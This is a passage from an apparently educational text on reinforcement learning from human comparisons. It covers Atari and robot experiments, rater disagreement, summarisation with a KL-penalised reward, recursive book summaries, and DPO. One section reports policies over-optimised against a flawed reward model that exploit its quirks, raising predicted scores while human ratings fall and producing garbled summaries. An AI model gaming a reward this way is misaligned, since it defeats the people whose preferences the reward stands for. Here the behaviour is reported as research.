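| Enduro | Human comparisons beat training on the real score with the same algorithm |

In most games, 5,500 human comparisons worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number from the program. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Q*bert are confusing to judge. In Enduro, a racing game, a policy that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it has little to learn from. Human raters helped by rewarding any progress towards the cars ahead.

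These tests have two weaknesses. Each result with human comparisons comes from a single run, while the results with the program are averages of three or five runs. The instructions to the raters also nearly spelled out the reward function. Hopper's raters, for instance, were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by its height. The tests therefore show that comparisons can convey a known goal to a policy, but they are weaker evidence that comparisons can convey a goal nobody can write down.

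The new behaviours are a better test of that. Besides the backflip, Christiano and colleagues taught another robot to run on one leg, using 800 comparisons, and taught the Enduro policy to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, using about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and the evidence that the training worked is that the behaviours look right on video.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would save little.

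People can only compare behavior the policy already produces. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which random play almost never scores, Ibarz and colleagues found that the policy made no progress when trained on comparisons alone, because no clip showed anything worth preferring. So they first trained the policy to imitate a human player and then improved it with comparisons. Across their nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the games, and in two it played better than any human.

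### Why comparisons and not scores

A score gives the reward model more information than a comparison, which carries about one bit. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons yield only a few hundred bits an hour from each person. Christiano and colleagues still chose comparisons, mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. A rater who gives a clip 7 out of 10 in the morning may give it 5 in the afternoon, once the policy has improved and the rater expects more, but would probably still prefer it to the same alternative.

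Christiano and colleagues give no figures for this consistency. Their experiment replaced people with a program that reported each clip's exact total reward. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons still worked much better than learning from these totals, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, where the researchers had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn more easily from comparisons, but not that people are better at giving them.

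Comparing clips also worked much better than comparing single frames. A person needs some time to understand what is going on in a clip, so Christiano and colleagues used the shortest clips for which this no longer took up most of the judging time.

### When raters disagree

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that there is one correct reward and that people's choices vary randomly around it. This is a reasonable approximation when everyone is judging whether a robot moved to the right. Developers later applied the same method to chatbots' answers, for which the assumption is much less accurate.

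In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in the first and 24% in the second. Most of the disagreements came from unclear requests or from differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be. Factual errors and similar faults played a part in only 14% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second. Reward models trained on these data scored one answer above the other by about as much in the disputed pairs as in pairs where the raters agreed. A policy trained on such a reward learns to produce the kind of answer that one side of each dispute prefers.

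Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given plenty of random pairs to compare, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by how often each one wins on average against the others. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the *Borda count*, and it can overrule a majority. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and two raters rank them B, C, A. Three of the five raters prefer A to B, but the model ranks B first because B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%.

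| | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest average and so gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that about 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If C, which nobody ranks first, were not in the data, A would get a higher reward than B. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that, in general, the reward for an answer depends on which other answers people compared it with.

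Siththaranjan and colleagues add that raters can gain by lying. If two of A's three supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 50% and A would get the highest reward. They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Developers can then treat a wide range as a sign that raters may disagree about the answer.

### Cycles and pairwise preference models

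Sometimes no set of scores can match the majority's preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Scores cannot reproduce this cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must also score higher than C. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

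If the first group is slightly larger than each of the other two, A gets a slightly higher reward. A policy trained to maximise that reward, with no penalty for drifting from its starting point, would always answer A, although nearly two thirds of raters prefer C.

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a *pairwise preference model*, which reads two answers together and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. This can represent a cycle. Since answers no longer have individual scores, they also change the aim of training and look for

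π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. In game theory this is a *Nash equilibrium*. With the three equal groups, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time, and it changes only slightly if one group is slightly larger. With the five raters in the table, the solution is always to answer A.

It is less clear how often cycles matter in practice. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no cycle, and that a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. But the second result assumes that people's rankings are drawn at random from a particular family of distributions, and real raters mostly agree that a helpful answer beats gibberish. A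 cycle among a few nearly equal answers would do little harm.

Pairwise models also take more computation to use. Scoring 100 answers takes 100 runs of a reward model, while comparing every pair takes 4,950 runs of a pairwise one. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes a model that avoids these extra runs by giving each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score, which is enough to represent cycles. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues show that such a model can fail to represent an answer that beats everything in a cycle, so they add an ordinary reward back in. Their combination improved a small model's result on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by only 1.23%, which suggests that cycles are not the main source of reward models' errors.

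Neither a reward model nor a pairwise model measures how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, most of whose users come from well-off families. Suppose 80% of users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, and gain 1 point from such an answer. The other 20% gain 10 points from an answer that includes the grant. Including the grant gives users 2 points on average, compared with 0.8 for leaving it out. But the comparisons show only that 80% of people prefer to leave it out, so both models would train the chatbot to do so.

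Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad this can get. They assume that each answer has a value to each user between 0 and 1, and that each user's own choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, where β sets how sharply those choices respond to differences in value. At β = 10, a user picks an answer worth 0.2 more than its rival 88% of the time. If each user makes one comparison, every training method has a worst case in which the best possible policy is about β/2 times as valuable to the average user as the policy the method produces, or five times as valuable at β = 10. Munos and colleagues' method never does worse than this. Training on a single reward model can do about twice as badly, and far worse when the policy has to stay close to its starting point.

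A better formula cannot recover information missing from the comparisons. For example, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the groups of raters in a dataset requires rankings of at least three answers, so comparisons of two answers are not enough.

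## Summarisation from human feedback

Comparing clips worked for robots and Atari games, and researchers at OpenAI then tried the same approach on language, starting with summaries. Most readers can say which of two summaries better describes a post, but nobody has a formula for summary quality. The usual substitute, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one a person wrote. A summary can share nearly all of them and still mix up who left whom. When Stiennon and colleagues had people compare pairs of summaries from a supervised model, ROUGE agreed with people's choices about 57% of the time, and on summaries from the team's best models it did no better than chance.

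Some of the same researchers had earlier trained a summariser on human comparisons, and it mostly learned to copy sentences from the source. The judges liked copied sentences, and they often chose differently than the researchers would have. Stiennon and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into the judges.

### From Reddit posts to a reward model

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues collected 123,169 posts whose authors had written a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. More than half came from a single forum about relationships. Training then went through four steps:

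1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a language model to imitate the authors' summaries.
2. Labellers see a post with two summaries of it, which may come from the current policy, an earlier model or the post's author, and pick the better one. The project collected 64,832 of these comparisons.
3. A copy of the supervised model becomes the reward model. It learns from the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry loss, with whole summaries in place of clips.
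4. Reinforcement learning starts from the supervised model and trains it to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

Labellers compared summaries in large batches, and after each batch the researchers retrained the reward model on all the data collected so far. Before seeing the post, a labeller read both summaries and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeller then read the post and compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, made some of the comparisons themselves, and dismissed the labellers who performed worst.

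When comparing summaries from a small supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% (±2%) of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% (±4%) of the time. Chance would give 50%. The labellers were therefore probably about as close to the researchers as the researchers were to one another. Much of the remaining disagreement came from hard cases. In one example, a woman dreads shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14. One summary wrongly says that she doubts whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Labellers chose the first summary by four to three.

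Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on part of the training data. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected one judgement per pair, because this let them label more pairs for the same money.

### The penalised reward

In the last step, the policy does not simply maximise the reward model's score. For a post x and a summary y, it receives

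R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the policy and π_SFT is the supervised model it started from. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the logarithm is the KL divergence of the policy from the supervised model, and β sets how much each unit of divergence costs.

The penalty has two terms. The first, −β log π(y | x), is large when the policy gives its own summary a low probability, so it rewards the policy for spreading probability over many summaries instead of settling on one formula. The second, +β log π_SFT(y | x), is very negative for text that the supervised model would almost never write. The reward model was trained on few summaries like that, so its scores for them are the least reliable.

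Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main runs. If the policy makes a summary 1,000 times as probable as it was under the supervised model, the penalty is 0.05 × log 1,000, or about 0.35. The summary has to score at least 0.35 higher to offset this penalty. With a difference of 0.35, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people would prefer the higher-scoring summary 59% of the time. Their 6.7-billion-parameter policy finished with a KL divergence of 14, which makes the average penalty 0.7. Over a 48-token summary, that divergence means each token is typically about 1.3 times as probable as before.

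If training could maximise the penalised reward perfectly, the result would be

π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ).

The sharpening formula for self-training is the special case in which the reward is the model's own log-probability. At β = 0.05, scoring 0.1 higher than another summary multiplies a summary's relative probability by e², about 7, and scoring a full point higher multiplies it by almost 500 million. A penalty this small therefore restrains the policy only loosely, and the result depends heavily on stopping training well before the optimum.

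### What people preferred

Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model to the original authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The figure for a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model was roughly 70%. When labellers graded single summaries from 1 to 7, they gave the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model the top overall grade 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the original authors' summaries and 20% for a supervised model of equal size. The summaries improved most in how much of the important information they covered.

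Part of the feedback models' advantage came from length. They learned to write summaries near the 48-token limit, and a longer summary has room for more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice using the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths and which models had written them. When they set the log ratio to zero, as if both summaries were equally long, the larger feedback model's win rate against the posters' own summaries fell by about 5 points, to around 65%. Length accounted for about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model.

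Outperforming the Reddit users' own summaries is also easier than it sounds, because users write them quickly and many are poor. The supervised models learned from these same summaries, so their weakness may come more from bad demonstrations than from imitation itself. A fair test would have given the supervised models equally careful demonstrations, but Stiennon and colleagues judged that too expensive.

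They also tested the models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without any further training. Labellers graded the results from 1 to 7:

| Source of the news summaries | Average grade | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 4.41 | 127 |
| 6.7B model, feedback on Reddit | 5.25 | 175 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on news | 5.40 | 300 |
| The news sites' own highlights | 5.54 | 314 |
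| T5, an 11B model, supervised on news | 5.92 | 316 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

The model trained with feedback on Reddit nearly matched a model of the same size trained on news, even though its summaries were little more than half as long. It had evidently learned something about summaries in general from the comparisons. But copying an article's first three sentences beat every model, and the news sites' own highlights did badly. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which a labeller had graded the opening sentences at least 3 points above the highlights. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, often because they assumed the reader had seen the headline, and in 10 they contained information that was not in the article. A model that imitated these highlights perfectly would have copied those faults.

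### Training further against the same reward model

The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with a labeller on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, about as often as two labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). When the researchers swapped people's roles in summaries of Reddit posts, the model scored the original higher than the altered version 97% of the time. Doubling the number of training comparisons raised the model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling its size raised it by about 1.8.

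The reward model also had quirks that a policy could exploit. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only about 65% of the time, while other people preferred it about 76% of the time. The model barely distinguished a post's title from the same title written twice. A smaller version usually gave summaries a higher score when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even for a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. It had probably learned this from the many relationship posts that ask for advice.

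To see how much these flaws matter, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for diverging from the supervised model. A little optimisation produced summaries that people liked more, as the reward model predicted. With further optimisation, the predicted ratings kept rising while people's actual ratings fell, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries people liked less. At a KL divergence of about 250, the policy summarised a 28-year-old's wish to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend had similar wording and misspellings, and several ended with "pls halp", though they still gave the rough gist of each post.

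A reward model that is right 97% of the time on summaries with swapped roles can therefore still be useless as a target, because the policy's summaries are not a fair sample of the cases the reward model was tested on. Optimising ROUGE went wrong even sooner, and the best summaries it produced were worse. Human comparison also became a weaker check, as two labellers agreed on about 71% of pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model but only about 60% from the feedback model. The second figure has a margin of error of 6 points, but a drop makes sense because two good summaries are harder to rank than two mediocre ones.

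### Books the judge has not read

A Reddit post takes a minute or two to read, so judging its summary is quick. Books take much longer. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), labellers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it. Comparing two summaries would require just as much reading, so judging is only slightly easier than writing, and the difference hardly helps.

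Wu and colleagues got around this by dividing the task. A program cuts the book into passages of around 600 tokens, and a model summarises each one in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the combined text. This continues until one summary covers the whole book. An average book of more than 100,000 words has about 200 passages at the lowest level, about 20 summaries at the next, and usually two more levels above that. The same model writes the summaries at every level. Because a passage from the middle of a book makes little sense alone, the model also receives the summaries that come just before it at the same level.

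The tree also reduces the reading needed to judge a summary. A labeller working one level up reads 10 to 13 short summaries, which cover 6,000 to 8,000 tokens of the book, and picks the better of two summaries of them. At the top, the labeller reads a handful of summaries that cover the entire book. If the lower summaries are good, the labeller should make much the same choice as someone who had read everything. Labellers took 10 to 15 minutes to write one summary in the tree or make a set of three comparisons.

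Without the tree, each data point would have taken over 50 times as much labour. In the time it took to produce about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, people could have summarised at most 2,000 books. Having each reader write several summaries of the same book would narrow the gap, but Wu and colleagues found it hard to get summaries that differed much from one another.

This is an example of *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising a model on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. People judge the model's summaries at one level by relying on summaries from the level below, which a model also wrote. This approach best suits tasks with natural parts, and a text is so simple to cut up that Wu and colleagues used a fixed program to do it. For a question such as which climate policies are the most promising, a person or a model would first have to decide what the parts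 are.

### Demonstrations against comparisons

The training followed the same steps as for Reddit posts: demonstrations, then comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This time the same trained labellers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons. Wu and colleagues could therefore run the test that had been too expensive before, but only on passages at the bottom of the tree and with a 6-billion-parameter model.

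Labellers took 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. A demonstration therefore took 6.5 minutes, while a single comparison would have taken 4 minutes. Reading the passage once and comparing three summaries with one another gives three comparisons, which reduces the time for each. In practice, comparisons averaged 1.8 minutes each, less than a third of the time for a demonstration.

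Training on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons gave about the same quality as imitating 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as much data, training on 10,000 of each did significantly better than imitating 20,000 demonstrations. At the times given above, the larger mixed set also takes less work, about 1,380 hours compared with about 2,170 for the 20,000 demonstrations.

Comparisons do surprisingly well, given that each one carries at most one bit of information while a written summary may carry thousands. Most of the information in a written summary describes one person's choice of words, which a model that already writes decent summaries doesn't need. A comparison shows which of two summaries the model already produces is better. This also fits the slow start, since comparing two bad summaries gives little information about how to write a good one. The result comes from one round of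 training on short passages, so it is weaker evidence about other tasks.

### Errors passed up the tree

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too new to be in the model's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and graded the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Because they had read the whole book, their grades did not depend on the tree of intermediate summaries.

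The best model had 175 billion parameters. Labellers gave a 6 to just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 to more than 15%, grades they sometimes gave to human summaries too. Wu and colleagues describe this as matching human quality for about 5% of books. On average, the model's summaries were far worse than people's. Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation at 175 billion parameters and did so by a smaller margin at 6 billion.

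The grades for whole books were also lower than the grades for any single step in the tree, because mistakes accumulate on the way up. If each summary keeps an important detail 80% of the time, the detail survives four levels only 41% of the time. At each level, the labellers judged a summary only against the text directly below it, so if a lower summary had confused two characters, a higher one that repeated the confusion counted as accurate.

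Dividing the book into passages itself caused some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand. The model described this as an offer of marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. A summary of Barack Obama's memoir left out his presidency. A summary of a mystery novel may omit a clue that looks trivial until the last chapter. It may also omit resentment that builds slowly between two characters, because no single passage contains enough of it to mention.

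More training at the higher levels unexpectedly did not help. Models trained only on the first branch of the tree did about as well on whole books as models trained on all of it, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues could not explain this and did not rule out a bug. They suggested, among other explanations, that poor lower-level summaries also made judgements at higher levels less reliable, since labellers agreed less often when the text they were judging was incoherent.

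They would have preferred to let labellers use the lower-level summaries as an aid and go back to the book whenever something looked wrong. This would have kept the book itself as the standard at every level. But their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the change would have made the labellers' task harder.

### Chat models

Stiennon and colleagues had suggested that the method would work for any task where people can compare samples, including dialogue. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to requests of all kinds. People wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers, and reinforcement learning against a reward model produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. ChatGPT, trained in nearly the same way, came out that November, and other companies soon used the method for their own assistants. These answers were harder to judge than summaries, because a labeller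 can check a summary against the original post but has no such text for checking an answer about medicine or law.

### Later evidence on judging long summaries

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that people are less careful judges of summaries than these methods assume, even with the source in front of them. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if every sentence is. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people apply that rule. They had five language models judge each sentence in four collections of summaries that people had already labelled as faithful or not. In two collections, the human labels matched the average of the sentence judgements better than the strict rule, whichever model did the judging. In the other two, this held for three of the five models.

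The researchers then checked sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had called faithful. Of 78 such sentences, 61 were unsupported. People had apparently accepted summaries that were mostly right. The summaries averaged only two to eight sentences, and errors are probably harder to notice in longer ones, though the researchers didn't test this. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to reward summaries that contain an occasional unsupported claim.

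Longer sources also make summaries harder to check. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in short descriptions of hotels. Only 24% passed two simple attention checks, despite being offered a bonus. Experts who reviewed a sample found that slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. These false marks were more common when the source text was longer, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a claim as false when they couldn't quickly find it.

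Careful people with a narrower task do much better. For *LongNovel* (2026), a test of whether models can detect errors in summaries of novels, two researchers labelled the errors by type. Their agreement was at least 0.82 for every type, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such careful work is expensive. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) cites a cost of $200 to $250 per book for 10 hours of checking, on top of the time needed to read it, and reports human checks for only one book.

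Results also depend on what people are asked to judge. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people rate summaries by humans and by five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summaries scored higher for information and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored higher for coherence. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies found models level with people because a single overall judgement mixes content with coherence. Their results only partly support this, because their raters also ranked the summaries overall and placed the human one above any given model's 66% to 90% of the time. Scoring each quality separately may have made the raters pay more attention to content.

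Researchers are relying less on human judges. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, surveyed papers from the main language-technology conferences. Among papers on generating long texts, the share that used human evaluation fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. Of the papers they read closely, half used language models as judges. Most papers that used human judges gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the work, and only about half of those with several judges reported how often the judges agreed.

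Model judges can read a whole novel in minutes, but their verdicts are hard to check when few people have read the same text. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that two models wrote from the full text of 25 famous books with summaries they wrote from memory. The model judges usually preferred the summaries based on the text, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others they often preferred the ones from memory. Without human readers, it is unclear whether the models had trouble with the long texts or the judges favoured the familiar version of the story.

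## Why learning a reward first can beat fitting the model directly

The summarisation projects used people's comparisons to train a reward model, then used the reward model to train a policy. In most published tests, this two-step route works better than training the policy on the comparisons directly. It isn't obvious why the reward model helps. As Swamy and colleagues point out, it contains only information that was already in the comparisons or in the language model it started from. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, a rule in information theory that processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. New answers from the policy add no information about people's preferences either, because the reward model scores them and no person does. By this reasoning, training on the comparisons directly should work at least as well.

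### Direct preference optimisation

The best-known direct method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has the same goal as RLHF with a KL penalty, which is to find the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward and π_ref is the *reference policy*, usually the supervised model. The ideal policy has the same form as for the summarisers:

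π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this for r in the goal cancels π_ref and leaves β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*) for each question. The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

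Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the reward is 1 for A and 2 for B. With β = 1, the weights are 0.8 × e ≈ 2.17 for A and 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 for B. They add up to Z ≈ 3.65, so the best policy answers A about 60% of the time and B about 40%. With β = 0.5 it answers B about 65% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it almost always answers B.

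DPO uses the rearranged formula in the other direction. Any policy π defines an *implicit reward*, β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), which is positive for answers that π makes more probable than the reference policy does and negative for answers it makes less probable. In the example with β = 1, the implicit reward is log(0.405 / 0.2) ≈ 0.70 for B and log(0.595 / 0.8) ≈ −0.30 for A. Both are 1.30 below the true rewards because they leave out β log Z(x), but the difference between them is exactly 1, the same as between the true rewards. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers the same method for image generators, notes that the missing constant cancels in any comparison of two answers to the same question.

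The Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference, so the implicit reward can take the place of a reward model's score. If people preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss is 0.69.

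DPO needs no separate reward model and no new answers from the policy. But *GIFT* (2025) explains that nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it sums over every possible answer. DPO can therefore learn from pairs of answers, where Z(x) cancels, but not from a score for a single answer.

### When the two routes should agree

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, DPO and the two-step route produce the same policy, regardless of how many comparisons there are or which answers they cover. The main condition is that the reward model and the policies can represent the same reward functions. The proof also assumes that every stage of training finds the true optimum and that the network can represent the best policies.

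Take β = 1. Training a reward model and training with DPO minimize the same loss over the same set of rewards, so both find the same reward, r̂, that best fits the comparisons. In DPO, r̂ is the implicit reward of some policy π̂, which means r̂ = log(π̂ / π_ref). Reinforcement learning on r̂ then looks for the policy proportional to π_ref × exp(r̂), which is π_ref × π̂ / π_ref = π̂. It therefore arrives at the same policy as DPO, but with the extra work of training a reward model and sampling new answers.

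A similar result can be proved for SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer a demonstration to its own answer. In a simple version, the model's own answers have no effect on the average update, because the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers always add up to 1. The average update is therefore the same as in ordinary imitation.

### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the two routes give the same results in practice. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, on about 93,000 of the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Both routes started from the same supervised model and used the same comparisons, DPO loss and settings. As usual, the reward model began as a copy of the supervised model.

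The direct, or *offline*, route trained the policy on the human comparisons. In the two-step, or *online*, route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new training pair for DPO. This isn't the usual form of reinforcement learning, because the policy isn't trained on the reward model's actual scores, but it means the two routes differ only in their training pairs.

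GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. A later version of the paper by Swamy and colleagues gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won, averaged over three runs:

| Training after the supervised stage | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online, from the supervised model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
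| Offline, then online | 59.3 | 59.4 |

After one pass of training each, the online method scored about 6 points higher than the offline method at both model sizes. When the smaller model had already had an offline round, adding an online round scored 7 points higher than adding a second offline round, even though the online round used no new human judgements.

The first version of the paper reported a larger lead of 10 to 12 points, which stayed roughly constant as the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons. The later version omits that experiment, so about 6 points is the safer figure for the full dataset. In the first version, the researchers also checked whether the online policies had only learned to score well with GPT-4o. They measured how well each policy met the training objective, which involves no AI judge, and the online policies still did better.

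### A simpler thing to learn

So at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues propose that a good reward is often simpler than the best policy for it, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. If so, training a reward model tends to find a simple reward, and the second step searches only the small part of all possible policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

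Suppose there are 1,000 simple rewards and a trillion possible policies, and each comparison rules out half of the remaining candidates. Ten comparisons are enough to identify a reward, and reinforcement learning can then find the best policy for it without more human judgements. Identifying a policy directly takes 40 comparisons. A direct method would also need only ten if it considered only the 1,000 policies that are optimal for a simple reward, and Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this. But they know of no practical way to restrict the search like that except by learning the reward first.

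This explanation is consistent with the data-processing inequality. The comparisons contain the same information in both routes, but the two-step route adds the assumption that people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule. If that assumption is wrong, the narrower search can leave out the policy people want.

Swamy and colleagues argue that DPO doesn't benefit from the same preference for simple solutions, even though a policy also defines a reward. A policy has to score every next token, and the right score depends on everything that could follow. With β = 1 and no reference policy, a token's score is the logarithm of the sum of exp(r) over every answer that could still follow from it. If one token can lead to two endings with rewards 0 and 3, its score is log(e⁰ + e³) ≈ 3.05. Another token whose two endings both have reward 2 gets log(2e²) ≈ 2.69. Real summaries have dozens of tokens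 and far too many possible endings to list. A reward model only has to check whether the finished summary mentions the main problem, while the policy has to allow for that mention from the first word.

Some theory supports the idea that learning to judge answers takes fewer examples than learning to produce them. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), on robots that choose among proposed actions, cites bounds for learning from experts who solve the same task in different ways. With n examples, the error of a policy that imitates the experts shrinks no faster than 1/√n, while the error of a learned verifier shrinks roughly as 1/n. Going from 100 examples to 10,000 therefore cuts the policy's error by a factor of 10 at best and the verifier's by about 100. These bounds compare imitation with learning from known rewards, so they don't apply directly to the choice between DPO and learning a reward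 first, where both methods learn from the same comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues also looked for evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They used reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. The smallest did almost as well as the largest, while a larger policy wrote clearly better summaries. This fits the hypothesis, but the larger reward models could also have had too little training data to benefit from their size. Stiennon and colleagues had found larger reward models somewhat more accurate, so size can matter even for judging summaries.

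The judge's size seems to matter more in harder subjects. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems whose answers are hard to verify, with a language model of up to 32 billion parameters as the judge. The policy's improvement depended on how much more capable the judge was than the policy. Judging an argument about an unfamiliar mathematical object probably requires a more complex function than judging a Reddit summary.

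### Two attempts to remove the advantage

If the explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is no simpler than producing. Swamy and colleagues tried to create two such tasks.

The first test used summaries of only two words, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. When an answer has just one token, the best policy follows directly from the rewards because there are no later tokens to plan for, and two-word summaries are close to that case. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. An online round raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%, while for ordinary summaries with the same model it rose from 49.7% to 59.3%.

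In the other task, a more complicated reward replaced the original one. This was ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on matching words in the same order. A perfect verifier would need to know the human summary of every post, and anyone who knew those summaries could copy them out, so judging and producing are about equally hard. The online round gave no benefit, with a score of 0.354 before it and 0.352 after. A second offline pass raised the score to 0.358, so the policy still had room to improve.

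Both results match the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. The reward model had no access to the human summaries, so it could only guess at the ROUGE-L score for a new post. A reward model that can't learn its task won't help a policy, even if judging is simpler than producing. For the two-word summaries, the reward model may have had few distinct answers to choose from. In their main experiments, the researchers sampled at a low *temperature*, which keeps a model close to its most likely tokens. If they did the same here, many of the 25 two-word answers would have been identical.

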